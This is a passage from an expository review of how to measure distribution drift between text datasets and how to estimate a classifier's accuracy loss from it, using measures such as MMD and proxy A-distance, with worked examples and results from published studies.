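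Taggers are less reliable on informal text. *Analysis of Named Entity Recognition and Linking for Tweets* (2014) reports that the worst tagger trained on microblog posts was more accurate than the best one trained without them. Taggers trained on tweets still made errors in *Annotating the Tweebank Corpus on Named Entity Recognition and Building NLP Models* (2022), where a standard spaCy tagger got 86.7 per cent of tags right and the best system, which used a language model made for tweets, got 95.4 per cent. If errors fell at random, about half of all runs of five tags would contain at least one mistake with the spaCy tagger, and about a fifth with the better system. Chang and colleagues' published code uses spaCy's small general-purpose English model.

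Such errors matter less when the training data are equally informal, because the 5-gram model then learns the same wrong sequences. They matter most when a classifier trained on edited prose is given chat messages. Structural drift then rises both because the grammar is different and because the tagger makes more mistakes, and the score does not separate the two causes.

All three scores are averages, and an average over a few words is unstable. Suppose the values of −ln P for single words are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 nats. Their average has a standard deviation of about 0.3 nats over 50 content words, but 1.4 nats over two. When a company that used to receive long emails starts to receive two-line comments, more texts will have extreme scores even if the customers' vocabulary hasn't changed, and an alarm with a fixed threshold would go off more often. Some comments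 have no score at all. "Not for me" contains no content words, and Chang and colleagues calculate structural drift only for texts with at least two tokens.

### What else changes an embedding

Evidence on how well embedding distances measure meaning comes mostly from historical linguistics, where researchers compare all the uses of a word in two periods. In *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022) scored 690 English words across five decades, from the 1960s to the 2000s, partly by average pairwise distance. None of the ten highest scores clearly came from a word gaining or losing a sense. "Mg" scored high because recipes containing "mg cholesterol" entered the collection in the 1990s, and "banish" because of a novel with a character called Banish. Both scored higher than "virtual", which did gain a new sense at that time, from computing.

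Grammar also affects the embeddings. Kutuzov and colleagues found that the vectors for "phone" formed three groups, depending on whether the word was a subject ("the phone rang"), an object ("grabbed the phone") or part of a compound ("phone number"). A text that uses the word in a less common role can therefore get a higher semantic score even though "phone" means the same thing.

Spelling also affects a word's vectors, as Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021) showed in *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection*. They sorted each word's vectors into clusters and found that the clusters largely followed the word's form, such as singular or plural. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the agreement between clusters and forms for English was 0.91 in BERT's first layer and still 0.39 in its last. Chang and colleagues largely avoid this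 problem by comparing only identical forms, and they use the last two layers of RoBERTa. However, this means they cannot compare "phones" in a new review with "phone" in the training data.

Some words score high whichever texts are compared, because they occur in such varied contexts. Kutuzov and colleagues found a high score for "progressive" between every pair of decades, with no sign of a new sense. In the two-number example, if half the training uses of "sick" mean "ill" and half mean "cool", a new review scores 0.5 whichever sense it uses, even though the classifier has seen plenty of both. Kutuzov and colleagues suggest comparing random halves of the same period. If the distance between the halves is as large as the distance between periods, the score reflects the word's ordinary variability.

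Another remedy is to measure the distance to the most similar earlier use instead of the average distance. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* and argued that average pairwise distance can miss small or emerging senses because ordinary uses dominate it. In tests on seven languages with general-purpose multilingual models, the nearest-use measure had a rank correlation of about 0.40 with human ratings of change, against 0.35 for the average. With a model trained to tell word senses apart, average pairwise distance reached 0.635. RoBERTa has no such training, which suggests that changing the model might improve the semantic score more than changing the formula.

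These tests are noisy too. Phan-Tat and colleagues found that the English benchmark in that comparison often counts the verb in "without landing" as the noun "land". The tests also measure change between whole collections, so they are only indirect evidence about a score for one review.

Over short periods, many apparent changes of meaning are false alarms. Umarova, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Current Semantic-change Quantification Methods Struggle with Discovery in the Wild*, asked volunteers to check the 15 words scored highest by a related method, which compares a word's average embedding in each period. Fourteen of the 15 had changed meaning between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but only three had on a Reddit forum about Liverpool Football Club between 2011–13 and 2017. The forum's time span is much closer to that of a deployed classifier, which usually faces a few years of change.

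Umarova and colleagues also explain why scores for rare words are unreliable. If a word has two equally common senses and occurs once in each collection, the senses will differ half the time by chance. Most words occur only once in a single review, so a high score for one review is weak evidence that a word's meaning is changing. A rise in the average over thousands of reviews is much better evidence.

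Slang such as "sick" is a particularly hard case. Aloraini and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *The BD-LSC Dataset*, tested systems on words with both slang and standard senses. GPT-4o with a few examples in its prompt did best overall, but every system's macro-F1 was only around 0.5 out of 1, mainly because rare slang senses were hard to recognise.

*Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (2026) measures semantic change without embeddings. It compares the words in each grammatical relation to the target word, so a researcher can see which ones caused a high score. The German noun "Seminar", for example, first appeared with words for teachers and directors and later with words for participants. But the method gave the English noun "face" a high score mainly because a few compound expressions had become more or less frequent. Changes of topic can therefore look like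 changes of meaning with this method too.

### Overlap and omissions

In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the correlations between the three scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.50, depending on the task and the pair of scores. At 0.50, a linear relation with one score accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other, and at 0.10 it accounts for one per cent. Each score therefore adds information, and together they predicted accuracy better than earlier metrics based on the texts alone. Some overlap is expected because grammar affects the embeddings and unusual words tend to occur in unusual contexts, so a high semantic score does not prove that any word has a new meaning.

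Other changes have no score of their own. Spelling is treated as vocabulary, so "gr8" is counted as a new word rather than a new spelling of "great". Averaging cancels out length, which Chang and colleagues' code records separately. Word order can change the meaning of a sentence while barely affecting any of the scores. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have the same words and the same tags, and each word has the same dictionary sense in both.

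The three scores can also miss differences in dialect grammar. In African American English, "The screen be freezing" means that the screen freezes regularly, while "The screen is freezing" describes what it is doing now. "Be" and "is" are both auxiliaries, so structural drift is the same for both sentences if they are tagged correctly. The vocabulary and semantic scores exclude both words because they are function words. If structural drift is higher for the sentence with "be", the tagger probably misread it. A low score therefore doesn't show that a classifier works for speakers of a dialect.

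### Register features as another way to divide language

A register is a variety of language suited to a situation, including its purpose, audience and medium. A formal complaint and a chat message can express the same opinion about the same broken laptop in different registers. A shift in register changes vocabulary, grammar and length together, so its effect is spread over several drift scores.

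Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, have a method for measuring this directly. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber counted 67 features in texts from 23 registers. The features include past-tense verbs, contractions, first-person pronouns and nominalisations, which are nouns formed from other words, such as "evaluation". He found that certain features tend to occur together and grouped them into six dimensions. A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its counts of the features in that dimension. One dimension runs from involved language, such as "I don't think it's worth it", to informational language, such as "Evaluation of the device revealed deficiencies". Other dimensions concern narrative and open persuasion.

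These features include function words that the measure of vocabulary drift leaves out, with separate features for "not" and several kinds of pronoun. The features are also easy to interpret, because a researcher can trace a change in a dimension to, for example, more contractions and fewer nominalisations.

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, used the 67 features to compare human writing with texts that seven language models produced in five registers. A simple classifier given only the feature counts told the two apart with 92 to 99 per cent accuracy within each register. The features would therefore probably help detect when customers start using language models to write their reviews and emails, a change that many companies now face. The experiment did not test whether a sentiment classifier makes more errors on such texts.

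Register features suit long texts better than single reviews. Nieth and colleagues put the minimum for stable measurements at about 400 tokens, and many features, such as split infinitives, will not occur in a two-line comment. Someone who monitors short reviews would have to pool many of them to get stable counts.

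## Measuring the distance between two whole datasets

A shop that plans to use its blender-review classifier on guitar reviews may want a single number for how much the two collections differ, rather than a score for each review. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues sorted the measures that give such a number into geometric, information-theoretic and higher-order families.

### Cosine distance between datasets

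Geometric measures calculate the distance between vectors that represent texts. A researcher can compare two whole datasets by averaging the embeddings in each one and calculating the cosine distance between the two averages.

Averaging embeddings can hide a large change. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, with glowing reviews at (1, 0), furious ones at (0, 1) and lukewarm ones at (0.5, 0.5). The source dataset is half glowing and half furious, and the target dataset is all lukewarm. Both averages are (0.5, 0.5), so the cosine distance between them is 0, even though a sentiment classifier is most likely to make mistakes on lukewarm reviews.

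Another method is to average the distance over every pair of one source text and one target text. In the example this gives about 0.29. But comparing the source with itself in the same way gives 0.5, because glowing and furious reviews are far apart, so the source would appear closer to the target than to itself.

### Divergences over word frequencies

Information-theoretic measures compare probability distributions, usually of word frequencies. They include the Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergences. A third member, the Rényi divergence, has an adjustable parameter α:

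D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log₂ Σ P(w)^α Q(w)^(1−α)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues used α = 0.99. With α below 1, a word missing from Q adds nothing to the sum, so the result stays finite as long as the two datasets share at least one word.

In the earlier three-word example, "excellent" makes up half of each dataset, and "guitar" replaces "blender" in the other half. Only "excellent" contributes to the sum, which is 0.5. The Rényi divergence is therefore log₂(0.5)/(−0.01), or 100 bits, whereas the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.5 bits and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite. Such values are meaningful only when compared with other values of the same measure.

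A simpler relative is vocabulary overlap, the share of the target's distinct words that also occur in the source. Here it is one half.

Word counts ignore context and synonyms, but they take little compute and don't depend on an embedding model, which can be an advantage with unusual text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) switched to token frequencies after embedding models gave implausible similarities between computer code and ordinary language.

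### Maximum mean discrepancy

Higher-order measures compare more than the average of each dataset. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this with a kernel, a function k(a, b) that gives the similarity of two embeddings. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²). It equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on σ. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) gives the formula for text datasets, which in words is:

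MMD² = average similarity within the source + average similarity within the target − 2 × average similarity between them

With 2σ² = 1, the average similarity in the example is 0.568 within the source, 1 within the target and 0.607 between them. MMD² is therefore 0.568 + 1 − 2 × 0.607, which is about 0.35, and MMD is about 0.6. MMD detects the change that the averaged embeddings did not show. If the two datasets were identical, the three terms would cancel and MMD would be 0.

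The result depends on the kernel and on the encoder, the model that produces the embeddings. *DataPrep-Bench* therefore uses the same encoder for all the datasets it compares.

### Proxy A-distance

The proxy A-distance measures how well a classifier can tell the two datasets apart. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, calculated it as follows:

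1. Label every source text 0 and every target text 1, ignoring sentiment.
2. Split the combined texts at random into two halves.
3. Train several simple classifiers on one half to predict whether a text comes from the source or the target.
4. Measure their errors on the other half, and call the lowest error e.
5. Calculate 2(1 − 2e).

The two datasets should be about the same size, since otherwise a classifier could get a low error by always choosing the larger one. If e is 0.5, the classifier does no better than chance and the distance is 0. If e is 0.1, the distance is 1.6, and if the classifier makes no mistakes, it is 2. Li and colleagues found a distance of 1.25 between their two collections of climate passages, which corresponds to an error of about 19 per cent.

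The formula comes from the H-divergence. For a given set of classifiers, this is twice the largest difference between how often a classifier outputs 1 on target texts and on source texts. A classifier that outputs 1 for 90 per cent of target texts and 10 per cent of source texts has an error of 0.1 and a difference of 0.8, which doubles to 1.6. Some researchers, including Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues, leave out the doubling, which doesn't affect correlations.

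Good embeddings can make the distance useless for ranking pairs of datasets. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, calculated it for six pairs of image datasets using a strong pretrained model. The distance was 2.00 for all six pairs, while the average accuracy of models adapted to the target ranged from 86 to 100 per cent. Text can have the same problem, because a classifier can separate blender reviews from guitar reviews almost perfectly by their nouns.

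### A bound on the target error

The interest in this distance comes largely from a theorem by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues. For a classifier h with two possible labels, it states:

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½d + C

Here d is the divergence between the two domains. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers of the same type as h, between how often the pair disagrees on the source and how often it disagrees on the target. Researchers usually estimate d with the proxy A-distance. C is the sum of the source and target errors of h*, the single classifier that minimizes this sum.

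The proof takes three steps:

1. When h is wrong about a target text, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on the source.
3. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

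Adding these together gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to C.

The bound is often too loose to be useful. If the source error is 10 per cent and the proxy A-distance is 1.6, the bound on the target error is 0.1 + 0.8 + C, which is at least 90 per cent, while guessing would be wrong only half the time. Even if C were zero, the bound would fall below 50 per cent only if the domain classifier misclassified more than 30 per cent of texts.

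A bound also gives only an upper limit on the error, and the actual error may be well below it. The divergence depends on the pair of classifiers whose disagreement changes most between the two domains, and the deployed classifier may not be one of them. If the deployed classifier ignores product names, its error can stay at 10 per cent even when the products change completely. Two target domains can therefore have the same divergence and very different errors.

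Ganin and colleagues reported a case where the distance between domains rose but the error fell. They tested a method that learns new features for Amazon reviews by reconstructing the reviews from corrupted copies. The new features made the domains easier to tell apart, which raised the proxy A-distance. Yet a linear classifier's average accuracy over twelve pairs of domains rose from 76.0 to 80.2 per cent.

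The last term, C, cannot be measured without target labels. If the target contains the same sentences as the source but every label is reversed, the divergence is 0, yet a classifier with no errors on the source is wrong about every target text. C is 1, because any classifier that is right about a sentence in one domain is wrong about it in the other. This is an extreme form of concept shift. Researchers who use the bound usually assume that C is small.

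When both datasets are labeled, a measure can account for changes in how the inputs relate to the labels. *Quantifying Data Similarity Using Cross Learning* (2025) trains a model on each dataset and tests it on the other. On synthetic data, the resulting score tracked similarity better than the Kullback-Leibler and Wasserstein distances, especially when the inputs were similar but their relation to the labels differed.

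### Twelve measures compared with actual drops

Since the bound does not show how well a distance predicts errors, researchers have to test it. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues did this for 12 measures in 130 pairings of source and target domains. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, on three tasks: part-of-speech tagging, named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations) and sentiment analysis. They then calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the source drop:

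| Measure | Tagging | Entity recognition | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Rényi | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Vocabulary overlap | −0.44 | −0.46 | −0.57 |
| Wasserstein | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| CORAL | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| MMD (four kernels) | 0.24 to 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.50 | 0.52 to 0.62 |
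| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. CORAL compares how the components of the embeddings vary together in each dataset. Vocabulary overlap has negative correlations because it measures similarity rather than distance.

No measure was best on all three tasks. The divergences over word frequencies did best on sentiment, and the proxy A-distance did best on tagging and fairly well on the other two. Cosine distance was nearly useless for tagging and sentiment. MMD's results depended heavily on the kernel. A rational quadratic kernel gave MMD its highest correlation in entity recognition (0.50) but nearly its lowest in tagging (0.25). The Gaussian kernel did the reverse, with 0.22 in entity recognition and 0.40 in tagging.

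If the relation is linear, a correlation of 0.71 accounts for half of the variation in the drop in accuracy, and one of 0.4 for about a sixth. The sentiment result is also uncertain because it comes from only five domains, which make 20 ordered pairs. Even if these pairs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.71 would run from about 0.4 to 0.9.

One of the five domains, movie reviews, probably had a large influence on the correlation. Accuracy fell by 0 to 8 points when a model trained on one of the four product categories was tested on another, and by 13 to 19 points when it was tested on movie reviews. Part of the larger drop occurred because movie reviews were harder to classify. Even a model trained on them scored only 83, compared with 91 to 94 for the product categories. A measure could therefore get a high correlation mainly by placing movie reviews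 far from everything else.

Difficulty mattered even more in entity recognition. A model trained on the news dataset CoNLL-2003 scored 90 on that dataset and 37 on a set of tweets, a source drop of 53 points. But a model trained on the tweets scored only 50 on them, so 40 of the 53 points were in-domain difference (90 − 50) and 13 were target drop (50 − 37).

Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues also tested whether each dataset was really a separate domain. They used the silhouette coefficient, which compares a text's average distance to other texts in its own dataset with its average distance to those in the nearest other dataset. The coefficient is close to 1 if the datasets form separate clusters, about 0 if they overlap, and negative if texts are on average closer to another dataset than to their own. Almost all the results were slightly negative or close to zero. The highest was 0.02, for the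 Jensen-Shannon divergence in sentiment analysis.

The datasets were therefore not distinct domains. A distance between two of them averages over several overlapping kinds of text, so a small group of unusual texts may cause most of the errors but barely affect the distance. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues recommend clustering the texts to find domains instead of treating each dataset as one. They also warn that if datasets overlap, something else, such as a different mix of labels, may explain the drop.

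### Why another study found no correlation

Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021), in *UDALM*, found no correlation between the proxy A-distance and performance on the target. They used four methods to train BERT to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews in four product categories, and averaged each method's results over the twelve ordered pairs of categories.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the source gave 89.9 per cent accuracy on the target. Domain-adversarial training, which penalises the model if a second classifier can tell source from target by its embeddings, reduced the distance, but accuracy fell to 87.7 per cent. Further training on unlabelled target text before fine-tuning reduced the distance by a similar amount, and accuracy rose to 90.8 per cent. UDALM, which continues that training during fine-tuning, had the highest accuracy, 91.7 per cent, though its distance was not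 much smaller than with ordinary fine-tuning.

This is consistent with the positive correlations for the proxy A-distance, because the two studies varied different things. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues compared different domains using one type of model trained in the same way, while Karouzos and colleagues compared different training methods on the same domains, which left them with only four averages to compare. A distance could rank new domains correctly for one model and still be a poor way to choose between models.

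Changing the training also changes the other terms in the bound. Adversarial training brought the domains closer but increased the error on the source domain. It could also increase C, for example by giving positive source reviews and negative target reviews similar embeddings. Karouzos and colleagues note that lowering an upper bound on the error does not necessarily lower the error.

Pooling results from different models can reverse the correlation between a similarity measure and performance. In *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) ran 816 experiments, training three models on one African language at a time and testing them on others. One of their measures, the cosine gap, is how much more similar sentences are to their translations than to sentences in general. In entity recognition, a larger gap went with better performance within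 each model, with rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.60. When they pooled the three models, the correlation was −0.18, an example of Simpson's paradox, because the model with the largest average gap had the lowest average score.

The study also suggests that some forms of cosine similarity are useful. Over all models and tasks, the average correlation was 0.34 for plain cosine similarity between translations and 0.41 for the gap. However, both measures need translated sentence pairs, and a shop comparing blender reviews with guitar reviews has no equivalent pairs.

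### Tests from 2025 and 2026

DistilBERT and BERT are now several generations old, so the exact correlations above are mainly of historical interest. Newer tests of the same measures have given mixed results.

*Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni, 2025) measured how much further training BERT on text from one domain improved its embeddings for tasks in others. The share of a task's word sequences that also occurred in the training text had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the improvement in a simple classifier trained on those embeddings. This is evidence that shared vocabulary matters, but the study used an old model and looked at gains from extra training, not losses in deployment.

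*A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) calculated Wasserstein distances between kinds of human writing. Four kinds were far from the rest, and detection performance fell most on three of them. The distances came mainly from surface features such as text length, so the result doesn't show that a change in meaning or grammar caused the falls.

Outside NLP, *OT on the Map* (2026) found that classifiers lost more accuracy when transferred between geographic regions that were further apart by a Wasserstein-type distance. It compared each transferred model with one trained on the target region, so the loss was a form of target drop. Distances based on embeddings predicted this loss better than physical distance did.

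Diniz and colleagues got weaker results for images. Across four benchmarks and several pretrained models, the correlation with accuracy on the target was 0.37 for a smaller MMD and only 0.04 for a smaller proxy A-distance. Some of this weakness came from pooling results, as in the African-language study. On one benchmark, the correlation for the proxy A-distance was between 0.42 and 0.76 within each pretrained model, but 0.32 when all the models were pooled. They were also predicting accuracy after the models had adapted to the target, rather than how much accuracy an unchanged model loses.

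### Why large samples make harmless changes significant

People who monitor a model often want a yes-or-no answer to whether the data have changed, and a two-sample test gives one. Its null hypothesis is that the source and target texts come from the same distribution, and it rejects this if the measured distance is larger than would be likely by chance.

A permutation test can show whether the distance between two datasets is larger than chance would explain. It pools the texts, then repeatedly assigns the labels "source" and "target" at random and recalculates the distance. If the real distance is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, it is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

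MMD is a common measure of the distance between two datasets, but simpler statistics work too. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) counts the source texts whose nearest neighbour is another source text. With 100 source and 100 target texts from the same distribution, the expected count is about 50. A count of 80 would be strong evidence that the distributions differ.

Zakharov and colleagues prove that their test is consistent, which means that the probability of detecting any fixed difference approaches 1 as the samples grow. Statisticians want this property, but it causes trouble in monitoring because large samples can make even a tiny difference statistically significant. Suppose "guitar" occurs in 1.0 per cent of source reviews and 1.1 per cent of target reviews. With 1,000 reviews on each side, the difference is about 0.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With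 a million on each side, it is about 7 standard errors, which would occur by chance less than once in a hundred billion times. The change in the reviews is the same in both cases, and it doesn't affect a classifier that ignores "guitar".

Larger changes can be harmless too. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examined four tabular datasets on which accuracy fell by less than 4.84 percentage points, the paper's threshold for harm. MMD and four other general shift detectors all scored at least 0.9 at separating shifted from unshifted data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detectors correctly flagged a change in the data, but a change lowers accuracy only if it increases the share of inputs that the model gets wrong.

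*USAD* (2026) argues for changing the null hypothesis to test whether two distributions are close enough, rather than exactly equal. A tiny difference then no longer triggers an alarm just because the sample is large. But someone has to choose the largest acceptable distance, and the same distance can be harmless for one classifier and harmful for another.

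## Turning drift into an accuracy estimate

A shop that finds a significant difference between blender reviews and guitar reviews still doesn't know how many guitar reviews its classifier will get wrong. A proxy A-distance of 1.4 doesn't help either, because it isn't in units of accuracy. To estimate accuracy from drift, the shop needs to fit a formula to cases where it knows both the drift and the errors. Researchers have done this in two ways, treating either each labelled domain or each labelled text as one data point.

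### Fitting a line through several labelled domains

Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, used whole domains as data points. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the source domain and test it on several other labelled domains, to find the source drop for each.
2. Measure the drift from the source to each of these domains.
3. Fit a straight line that gives the drop as a function of the drift.
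4. Measure the drift from the source to the new, unlabelled domain and read the predicted drop off the line.

Suppose a classifier trained on blender reviews loses 2, 3 and 7 points of accuracy on three labelled domains whose drift from the source is 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The best-fitting line is drop = 5 × drift − 1. If guitar reviews have a drift of 1.2, the predicted drop is 5 points, so a classifier that scores 90 per cent on blender reviews should score about 85 per cent on guitar reviews.

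The line is valid only for the classifier it came from. When Elsahar and Gallé plotted drift against lost accuracy, the trend differed between trained models, so the same amount of drift could correspond to different losses in accuracy.

Elsahar and Gallé tried six measures, which fall into three families. Two are versions of the proxy A-distance, which depends on how well a second classifier can tell source from target. The ordinary version uses the texts themselves, so it picks up any difference, relevant to the task or not. They give the example of the "To:" line in newsgroup messages, which is a strong clue to where a message comes from but has little to do with finding the names of people and places. Their modified version gives the second classifier only the output of the deployed model's last layer. Training should have removed most of what the task doesn't need from that layer, so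 a difference that remains there is more likely to affect accuracy.

Another two measures use the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the label it chooses. Both subtract the average confidence on target texts from the average confidence on source texts. Neural networks are often overconfident, so one of the two measures first rescales the probabilities to fit the correct labels of some held-out source texts.

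Methods in the last family, reverse classification accuracy, train a new classifier on the old one's predictions. The shop's classifier labels the guitar reviews, and a new classifier learns from those labels, mistakes included. The shop then tests both classifiers on labelled blender reviews. If the new one does much worse, the guitar reviews probably differ in a way that affects accuracy. Some of the gap comes simply from training on the old classifier's mistakes, so a modified version compares the new classifier with one trained on blender reviews that the old classifier labelled.

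Elsahar and Gallé tested these measures on recurrent networks. For sentiment analysis they had 23 domains (21 Amazon categories, Yelp reviews and IMDB film reviews), which make 506 ordered pairs. For part-of-speech tagging they had 8 domains and 56 pairs. The baseline always predicted the average drop over the other labelled domains. The errors below are in percentage points:

| Measure | Sentiment, average error | Sentiment, largest error | Tagging, average error | Tagging, largest error |
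|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-drop baseline | 5.20 | 12.77 | 1.06 | 1.67 |
| Reverse classification | 2.88 | 7.17 | 1.08 | 1.58 |
| Reverse classification, modified | 2.92 | 7.42 | 1.05 | 1.42 |
| Confidence | 2.85 | 8.86 | 0.89 | 1.75 |
| Confidence, rescaled | 2.67 | 8.13 | 1.12 | 1.83 |
| Proxy A-distance | 2.51 | 8.16 | 1.24 | 1.70 |
| Proxy A-distance, modified | 2.15 | 4.64 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
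| All six together | 2.22 | 5.02 | 1.03 | 1.78 |

On sentiment, every measure removed at least 44 per cent of the baseline's average error, and the modified proxy A-distance removed 59 per cent. On tagging, there was little to gain, and the best two measures improved on the baseline by 0.17 of a point while three of the six did worse. Elsahar and Gallé write that all their metrics improved significantly on the baseline, but their figures support this only for sentiment.

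Using all six measures did not give the best estimate on either task. Tagging has 8 domains, so setting aside the source and target leaves only 6 for fitting, fewer than the seven coefficients in a regression on six measures. Labelling the domains takes the most effort, but Elsahar and Gallé judged the error acceptable with as few as three, and the team has to label them only once.

### A harmless change that ruins the estimate

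Elsahar and Gallé also tested the effect of a difference between source and target that is unrelated to the task of predicting sentiment. They put one tag at the start of every source review and a different tag at the start of every target review, which makes the two domains trivial to tell apart. Something similar would happen if a shop's new app added "Sent from my phone" to every review.

The ordinary proxy A-distance reached its maximum for every pair of domains. A line fitted to points with the same drift can only predict the average drop, so the average error was identical to the baseline's, at 4.35 points. The modified version did slightly worse, at 4.60. The reverse-classification measures had errors of about 3.6 points and the confidence measures about 2.8.

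The modified version's failure was surprising because a sentiment classifier doesn't need the tag and should have learned to discard it. In two-layer networks, the last layer still contained enough information about the tag to identify the domain almost perfectly. But in five-layer networks, the distances between domains varied again, which suggests that the deeper networks had learned to ignore the tag.

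### Learning from a single labelled domain

Many teams have labels for only one domain, which is not enough to fit a line. Chang and colleagues therefore treated single texts as data points:

1. Run the classifier on labelled source texts that were not in its training data, and record whether each answer is right or wrong.
2. Measure the drift of each of these texts from the training data.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a right answer from the drift.
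4. Apply it to every new text and average the probabilities. The average is the estimated accuracy.

With one drift score, the formula in step 3 is:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × drift))

Fitting the regression to the source texts gives the values of a and b. If a is 4 and b is −0.3, the laptop review "The screen is great", which had a vocabulary drift of 3.91 nats in the earlier example, has a 0.94 probability of a correct prediction. The book review "The prose is gritty", at 8.86 nats, has a probability of 0.79. If these were the only two new texts, the estimated accuracy would be the mean of these probabilities, about 87 per cent. If there are several drift scores, each has its own coefficient in place of b.

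When a standard logistic regression is fitted to the source texts, its predicted probabilities for those texts always average to the classifier's observed accuracy, so if the classifier is right on 90 per cent of them, the average is 0.90. The estimate for new text can differ from 90 per cent only if the new text has different drift scores. If drift has no relation to errors within the source, b is zero and the method predicts no loss for any new text.

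The method assumes that drift is related to errors in the same way inside and outside the source domain, which can easily be false. A blender review full of unusual words may be hard to classify because the customer is rambling or joking, whereas a guitar review has them because it is about a guitar. The regression would learn from the blender reviews to associate unusual words with errors, and would then predict too many errors on the guitar reviews. Guitar reviews may also have higher drift than almost any blender review, so the regression would have to extrapolate.

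### Two yardsticks

A team could use these probabilities to find the texts the classifier is most likely to get wrong, or to estimate its overall accuracy. Chang and colleagues used a different measure for each purpose.

They used ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a score picks out the texts a classifier gets wrong. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a classifier gets three texts right, with predicted probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and two texts wrong, with 0.80 and 0.60. The right answer has the higher probability in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

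The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. The five probabilities average 0.79, which gives an estimated accuracy of 79 per cent, but the true accuracy is 60 per cent. Halving all of them would lower the estimate to about 40 per cent and leave the AUC at 0.83.

They measured the error of accuracy estimates as root mean square error (RMSE), expressed as a percentage of the RMSE of a no-drop baseline, which predicts that accuracy on new text will equal accuracy on the source. Suppose a classifier scores 90 per cent on its source and 87 and 86 per cent on two new domains. The baseline is off by 3 and 4 points. A metric that predicts 88 per cent for both is off by 1 and 2 points, so its relative error is √(1² + 2²) / √(3² + 4²), or 45 per cent. If it predicted 83 and 80 per cent, it would be off by 4 and 6 points, and its relative error would be 144 per cent. Any value above 100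 per cent means that the metric's estimates were less accurate than the baseline's.

Medical statisticians make a similar distinction between discrimination and calibration. As *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* explains, a model discriminates well if it ranks patients correctly by outcome, and is well calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of the patients given a 30 per cent risk later have the event. An accuracy estimate can be correct without full calibration, because only the average has to be right.

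### From telephone calls to fiction

A metric can do well on one yardstick and badly on the other. Chang and colleagues give the example of a model for natural language inference that they trained on transcribed telephone conversations and tested on fiction. Its accuracy fell from 87.9 to 84.1 per cent. They compared the combination of vocabulary, structural and semantic drift with the embedding distance after fine-tuning, which is the average cosine distance between a new text and the training texts in the deployed model's own embeddings:

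| Method | ROC AUC | Error of the accuracy estimate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No-drop baseline | 0.500 | 3.8 |
| Vocabulary, structural and semantic drift | 0.532 | 0.9 |
| Embedding distance after fine-tuning | 0.702 | 7.2 |

The embedding distance was much better at ranking texts, but its accuracy estimate was almost twice as far off as assuming no change. This is probably because fine-tuning fits the embeddings to the source domain, so distances there are not comparable with distances elsewhere. Suppose the model nearly always classifies source texts at a distance of 0.1 correctly but often misclassifies those at 0.3. If every distance in the new domain is 0.2 higher, the ranking is unchanged, but the regression assigns a high risk of error even to easy texts and predicts a large drop in accuracy that may not happen.

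The three drift scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones, but the accuracy estimate based on them was good. Overestimates for some texts can cancel underestimates for others when averaged over a whole domain.

### The full experiment

The telephone-to-fiction case is one of many that Chang and colleagues tested. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on three datasets:

- **Amazon reviews by category.** Each of the 43 product categories had up to 100,000 reviews.
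- **Amazon reviews by year.** Each year from 2001 to 2015 had 33,000 training reviews, and the tests used only later years.
- **MNLI by source.** MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, from sources such as government documents and magazine articles. Five sources had training data, about 77,000 examples each, and ten had test data. They trained five models per source to even out chance differences between training runs.

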